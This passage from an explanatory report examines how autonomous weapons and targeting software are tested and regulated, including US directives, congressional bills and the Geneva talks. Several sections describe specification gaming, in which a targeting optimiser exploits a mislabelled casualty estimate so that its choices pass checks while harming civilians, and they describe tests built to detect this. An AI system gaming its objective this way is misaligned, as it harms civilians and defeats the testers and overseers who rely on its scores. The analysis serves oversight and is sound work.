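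States also disagree about whether targeting software that doesn't fire anything counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. A government that decides it doesn't may never review the software under Article 36, even if the software proposes thousands of targets.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

If a weapon completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials, provided none failed.

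| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Live tests of aircraft and missiles rarely reach such numbers. If all 21 of the X-62A's AI test flights had been identical trials without a failure, they would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 13% per flight. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can mean many failures in a large war. At that rate, there would have been about 257 failures among the drone hits that Ukraine recorded in October 2026.

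Testers can run far more trials in simulators, but the trials must be independent. If they run a weapon 300 times in each of ten simulated villages, and it fails only in villages with a certain kind of market, the 3,000 runs are closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and an optimiser can select different ones. Suppose a region has 2,000 depots, each beside a block of flats, and a strike on any of them would cause 14 casualties, above the cutoff of 10. The database wrongly lists one block as offices, so the casualty estimate there is zero at night, while the other 1,999 estimates are correct. Testers draw a depot at random 3,000 times and record a failure each time the software approves a strike.

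There is a 22% chance that the testers never draw the mislabelled site, in which case the software gets a perfect record. Their conclusion that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials would be correct for depots drawn at random, since the true rate is 1 in 2,000. But a planner that can search the whole region will find the one depot with an estimate of zero every time, so every strike it proposes will be a failure.

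Testers could expose this by letting the planner search as freely as it would in use and then counting the simulated residents. Each map would provide only one trial, because the planner would pick the same depot on every run. For 3,000 independent trials, they would need 3,000 different maps, each with its own realistic mistakes.

When many versions of a system are tested, one can pass by chance. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of its software, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and testers give each version 3,000 fresh trials. The chance that at least one version completes its trials without a failure is about 64%. If the company fields that version, the buyer needs to know about the other 19 to interpret its test record.

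### What a test for gaming would need

A test for gaming needs a measure of actual harm separate from the one used to score the system. In a simulator, testers can place people in buildings, leave them out of the system's data, and count how many each strike would injure. They can then compare estimated and actual casualties for plans picked at random and for plans the system chose. If the estimates are accurate for the random plans but much too low for the chosen ones, the system is exploiting errors in the estimates. Testers can also give the system more plans to choose from and see whether estimated casualties fall while actual casualties rise.

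Testers also have to deliberately look for loopholes. They could plant a few wrong labels in the database and see whether the planner favours them, or run a second optimiser that searches for plans with the largest gap between estimated and actual harm. This finds rare errors much faster than random sampling, but it can't find a kind of error that the simulator doesn't contain, such as families sheltering in a building that everyone believes is empty.

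Testers and legal reviewers would have to repeat their work after every update, including changes to maps, labels and population tables. Correcting one error can also lead the planner to exploit whichever remaining error gives it the highest score.

| What a test for gaming needs | Nearest public American rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate measure of true harm | The 2024 manual requires test data that developers have not seen | The hidden data may contain the same wrong labels |
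| A deliberate search for loopholes | The directive requires analysis of emergent behaviour, and the manual requires tests against attempts to deceive the AI | Testers need not search for errors that the system's own score rewards |
| Retesting after every update | The directive requires "appropriate" tests of further changes | Testers decide how much to repeat, and a new map may not count as a change |

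No public regime appears to require all three for weapons. The American rules come closest on retesting, and they allow a test team to do the rest. Article 36 requires a legal conclusion but lets the state decide what evidence to base it on.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

DARPA is trying to develop better tests through ASIMOV, a programme to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme is not building weapons. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including the defence companies Lockheed Martin and RTX, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

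In an earlier study, *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) tried to turn ethical principles into a checklist. They collected 565 possible risks from hundreds of documents and wrote each as a question so that officials could turn it into a contract requirement. This makes it harder for a supplier to ignore ethics, but the supplier can also satisfy each requirement on paper without reducing the risk.

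*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed result with a link to ASIMOV. The paper credits DARPA for funding without naming the programme, but the team includes staff from Kitware and Duality Robotics, and Duality AI (2025) announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV. REBAR breaks five broad principles, such as "responsible" and "reliable", into 135 things a computer can check in a simulation. For example, a system may have to detect a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which it is visible.

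Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for military targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 versions of the mission. They varied the drone's approach, the concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone recognised soldiers, civilians and vehicles well, and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in easy scenarios, and Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

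Testing only for mission success would have missed this. But the result is not evidence of gaming, because the drone may have had no rule about distance to bystanders. The paper's listed conditions for engaging a target include confident detection and several viewpoints, but not that distance. REBAR also varies conditions across chosen ranges rather than searching for the plan that best exploits an error.

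REBAR's score can rise when a system fails a check. Each check has a difficulty rating, and a group of checks gets the rating of the easiest one the system passed. In the paper's example, a system passes checks rated 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30. On the next run it fails the check rated 30, and its score rises to 50. Diller and colleagues also report a confidence figure, which falls from 100% to about 67%, so a reader who sees both numbers can spot the problem. But an official who used only the score to choose between two drones could pick the one that failed more checks.

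Work at the University of New South Wales shows how much the method of combining such scores matters. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that acceptable measures of ethical attributes, including proportionality, already exist. They calculate each measure's weight from how much it varies across simulations. In their invented example, an autonomous weapon scores 15 for protecting its own forces and 4 for proportionality in one scenario, and 8 and 10 in another.

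| How the weights are set | Weight on proportionality | Scenario that ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| From variation in the simulations | 0.46 | The one that favours force protection |
| From how far the simulations differ from an expert's expectations | 0.93 | The one that favours proportionality |
| From how each measure's variation compares with the other's | 0.50 | The one that favours force protection |

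The ranking determines where the weapon seems most suitable, and it changes with the method even when the weapon stays the same. Akay and colleagues also write that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then vary little. That may help a program tell scenarios apart, but it would be a dangerous way to judge a weapon that kills many civilians in every scenario.

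Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme, so it should be at or near its end. No final results or agreed benchmark seems to be public. Drinkall calls benchmarks for military language models a necessary but insufficient step, and that description also fits REBAR.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to assess independently whether weapons work. The armed services run most of the tests, while the office approves plans for major programmes, checks the results and reports to Congress. It also wrote the 2024 manual on AI, and under Directive 3000.09 it can decide how much extra testing a changed weapon needs.

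On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to the office, saying it did redundant work and the change would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and was reduced to 30. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the Pentagon also ended all work for the office by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that managed the office's test data.

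A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes oversaw weapons in fields they didn't know. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months. They told the auditors that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 in 2024, partly because some had ended or merged. Some posts have since returned, and the report lists 45 authorised civilian positions in January 2026.

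The staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office don't prove that any weapon has become less safe. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) said that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. The services still have to test their weapons, but a service that wants a weapon quickly has less reason than an independent tester to look for a loophole in it.

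Weapons bought through faster routes may get the least outside scrutiny. In a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August, members of Congress cited GAO's finding that the testing office oversaw only 15 of about 110 "middle tier" efforts, which are meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. Some of the testing office's staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

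Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026, it had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the watchdog group POGO has put copies online and that congressional leaders demanded an explanation. In their letter, the leaders asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They also asked what analysis had supported the cuts, since the Pentagon had given GAO none by May 2026.

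## Who decides whether such a weapon may be used?

Officials decide whether a weapon may enter service after testers report to them, and a commander later decides whether to launch it. The Pentagon, Congress, treaty negotiators and software suppliers all make or propose rules for these decisions. Most of the rules concern the human role. They rarely mention the weapon's objective, although two weapons with identical paperwork could produce very different results if engineers had given them different objectives.

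### The American approval process

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, most need approval from senior officials on top of the usual tests and legal review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two stages of approval. Before formal development starts, three officials must agree: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2026 defence authorisation act, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver.

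The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, from sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

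Aegis fits the second exemption when it shoots down missiles while a ship's crew supervises it.

The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools, unarmed drones, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion seems to apply to decision-support software such as Maven. A program that compares thousands of possible targets could therefore enter service without the senior review, although it has far more ways to exploit an error than a missile that homes on one type of radar.

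For weapons that do need the review, the requirements mostly concern behaviour, such as finishing an attack within the time and area the commander intended. These constraints are useful, but they don't specify the weapon's objective.

In the earlier example of a depot attack, a program with only a casualty limit chose the plan with 10 expected casualties, while one that also deducted points for casualties chose the plan with 4. An operator could give both programs the same area, time and limit.

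Officials reviewing a weapon could ask how engineers had scored it. The directive gives them some basis for asking, because it requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which calls for auditable methods and design. But that principle includes no standard for judging whether an objective is good.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

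The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with care and within the law, but not to control it manually. They also need proper training and an interface they can readily understand. An operator who picks an area and a type of target an hour before the attack could meet these requirements without seeing what the weapon hits.

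Official statements can make the rule sound stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cites the directive and says that a human operator has "always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. "In the loop" usually describes a semi-autonomous weapon, whose operator selects the target. The directive also permits autonomous weapons, which leave the operator out of the loop. The official may have been describing what American forces do now, but the directive does not require them to keep an operator in the loop.

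Deciding how much weight to give a civilian death against a target's value is one of the most important human judgments built into an autonomous weapon. Engineers may have made that decision years before a launch, perhaps without realising that it was a legal and moral one. Since the directive refers to the judgment of commanders and operators, reviewers could find the operator's role appropriate without asking who set that weight.

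### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. It also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that.

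Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected a week later in a letter that his office has published. He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked whether anyone had analysed the risk to American troops. One of his concerns was that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians, leading the host country to close its bases to American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had received no reply.

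Supporters of a faster process also have reasonable arguments. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months, and that the military must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Autonomous weapons could also keep working where jamming cuts the link to an operator. According to the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. government argued in 2018 that automated identification can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

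A revised directive could improve the rules, for example by ordering testers to write procedures for reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's current testing manual lacks. Whether yearly reviews would help depends on what the reviewers look for.

Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the West Point experiment on automation bias, was responsible for updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text can adapt to new technology, and that the revision is not a great worry because the military will want reliable weapons. This argument is persuasive for faults that endanger a weapon's own side, such as a drone turning back towards its launcher, but less reassuring about specification gaming. A weapon that exploits wrong population figures may hit its chosen target every time, while the error harms civilians on the other side, whom the force may never count.

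The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised directive seems to have become public by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished the text without releasing it. By law, the defense secretary must give the congressional defense committees an explanation of any change within 30 days, so members of Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

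### A command built for rapid change

While the directive was under revision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports his argument that Ukraine's success comes from its ability to adapt, not from any one type of drone. The command is supposed to let troops, engineers and entrepreneurs work together on quick improvements, and to put more decisions and money closer to front-line units.

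A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. A 30 November memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), gives the team until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander and until 1 October 2027 to have the command ready for its first operations. Creating a new unified combatant command requires an act of Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

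Senior review happens once before development and once before fielding, which makes it hard to combine with quick improvements. Suppose a front-line unit finds that its drones waste time on lorries, and an engineer doubles the score for rocket launchers that afternoon. Under a ratio test of proportionality, that would also double the casualties allowed for a launcher. The directive requires new tests when a weapon's operating state changes, but a unit in combat may see the new score as a minor setting change. Slowing every adjustment would also be risky, because a unit that can't update its software may lose its drones to new jamming. A workable rule could let units change radio and navigation settings freely, but require approval for anything that affects the score or the casualty limit.

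The command's approved mission also includes a measure of success. It must deliver combat power "while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the weapons used against it. By that measure, a $1,000 drone that destroys a $100,000 lorry counts as a success whether the lorry was carrying shells or flour. This makes sense for deciding which drones to buy, but as a weapon's objective it would favour expensive targets over important ones and ignore civilian deaths. Nothing in the memo suggests that anyone plans to train a weapon on this measure, but such measures can also influence people's choice of targets. Ukrainian units changed which targets they attacked when the government changed the points awarded for them.

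### The bills in Congress

Congress could write stricter rules into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft supports wider use of autonomous weapons but would turn the directive's review process into law. It would also require:

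- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the weapon;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough data for the people monitoring the weapon;
- records of the data and logic behind the choice of target;
- a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

A separate provision would prohibit using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Another would have the Pentagon assess whether AI is eroding essential military skills, which bears on whether people can still judge a strike without the software's help.

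The first three requirements concern people's ability to intervene. They would help if a weapon visibly went wrong, but a weapon that games its objective may look normal on the operator's screen. An operator also can't intervene when jamming has cut the link.

The requirement to record the logic of target selection comes closest to governing the objective. After a strike on the mislabelled flats, for instance, investigators could see from the record that the weapon selected them because it estimated zero casualties. They could then correct the label and search for other strikes based on the same kind of error. The records would be much less useful if they showed only that a neural network had scored the chosen target 0.91 and another 0.88.

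The repository can only include failures that someone notices and reports, and specification gaming can look like success. The draft would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. That version would direct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would leave more of the decisions to the Pentagon. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress, and in June the full Senate had not yet taken up its bill. NOTUS noted that the text does not spell out what human judgment in an attack would involve, so a final law could repeat the directive's vaguest phrase without defining it.

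### The civilian-harm staff

Objectives and casualty estimates are less dangerous when somebody has the job of questioning them. In 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm, which created a specialist centre and placed advisers in military headquarters. Under his successor, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon began to dismantle the programme in 2025, and few of the specialists remained when the school in Minab was struck.

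Gallego asks in his letter whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body working on such weapons, has anyone assigned to address civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. The stage matters because a specialist who joins during development can object that a score leaves out damage to the water supply, or ask where the population figures came from, while one who arrives after fielding can usually only investigate the strikes.

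Restoring the staff would not guarantee better objectives, because officials can overrule an objection, as they did before the Mosul strike of March 2016. An adviser also needs the authority to delay a strike or a software release, or at least a commander who must answer the objection.

### The text agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block or weaken a proposal. On 4 September 2026, after three years of meetings, its group of experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument.

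The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a speech-recognition transcript of the meeting. Its elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to it. They also call for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and arrangements for responsibility. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

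That requirement could affect a weapon's design more than anything else in the text. Predicting what a searching planner will choose requires knowing what it is searching for, so a strict reading would oblige a state to examine the objective and the data behind the planner's estimates. A looser reading would require knowing only the size of the warhead and the area the weapon will search. The agreed elements leave states room to choose, and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

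The ICRC (2026) wanted the text to include more of its proposed limits. Its rule that a weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature would directly restrict what engineers could reward in the weapon's objective. In World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, campaigners complain that the agreed text does not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people, and that the United States, Russia and their allies tried to weaken it. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

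Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds a gap in the text for weapons that lose contact with their operators. The text covers human control before and during the mission, but once jamming begins, only choices made before launch can still count towards anyone's liability. A commander might then escape blame for a death that nobody intended or foresaw. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says the commander remains accountable under existing law. Both positions can be correct if a commander is responsible in principle but hard to convict.

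The choices made before launch include the casualty limit, the types of target and the score the weapon tries to maximize. If the law held someone answerable for approving these choices, losing contact with the weapon would matter less, because investigators could still judge whether the instructions were reasonable. A rule based only on whether an operator was watching would not help them assign responsibility when nobody could watch the drone.

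### The November conference

Governments met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Their positions were far apart.

| State | What it wanted in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a binding protocol, finished as soon as possible |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support that builds on the September text |
| China | A mandate that every party can accept |
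| Russia | More discussion, with no new restrictions, and each state free to choose its form of human control |
| United States | Five years to discuss voluntary guidelines |

In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots gives its count of supporting states halfway through the week. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year.

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes a compromise at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that gives countries two years to propose regulations, which may turn out to be binding or optional. One campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger". The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and called it significant progress, in a statement reprinted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

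The parties agreed for the first time to work on a text, but none has promised to accept binding limits. Reports differ on who objected. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations, whereas the Swissinfo article that Ziegler quotes names the United States among the opponents of a binding mandate. Both could be right, since the decision needed every party's consent.

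The existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to anyone who launches an autonomous weapon, so NPR overstates the case when it concludes that these weapons will remain unregulated for at least two years. However, the rules do not specify how an engineer should turn them into a score, and a treaty that only demanded human control would not solve that problem. Armies will keep fielding new software during those two years.

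### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI to the military can set their own conditions. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures never before used against a major American technology company.

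The two sides disagreed about who should decide. A government can argue that elected leaders and courts should determine how its armed forces fight, and that no army can depend on software whose maker may object in the middle of a war. A supplier can answer that it knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and that the law permits some uses for which the model is not yet reliable enough. Both arguments have merit, but a contract is a poor way to settle them because it binds only one company. If one supplier refuses, the Pentagon can turn to another or, as NSPM-11 encourages, adapt an open-source model whose developer has no say in its use.

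Neither "any lawful use" nor a ban on fully autonomous weapons determines what the software's objective should be. "Any lawful use" permits every objective that the law allows, and the law doesn't specify how to weigh lives against military advantage. A ban covers only weapons that act without a person making the final decision. A targeting cell could comply with it and still use a language model to rank a thousand targets for people to approve, in an order determined by the model's training.

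Suppliers have knowledge that military reviewers lack. A company that trains a general language model decides which answers to reward, often long before any armed force buys the model. If that training taught the model to sound thorough, reviewers who begin with the military's own instructions would miss this, so they would need the supplier to disclose how it trained the model and what failures it had found. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the text agreed in Geneva assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems, which treat such information as a commercial secret.
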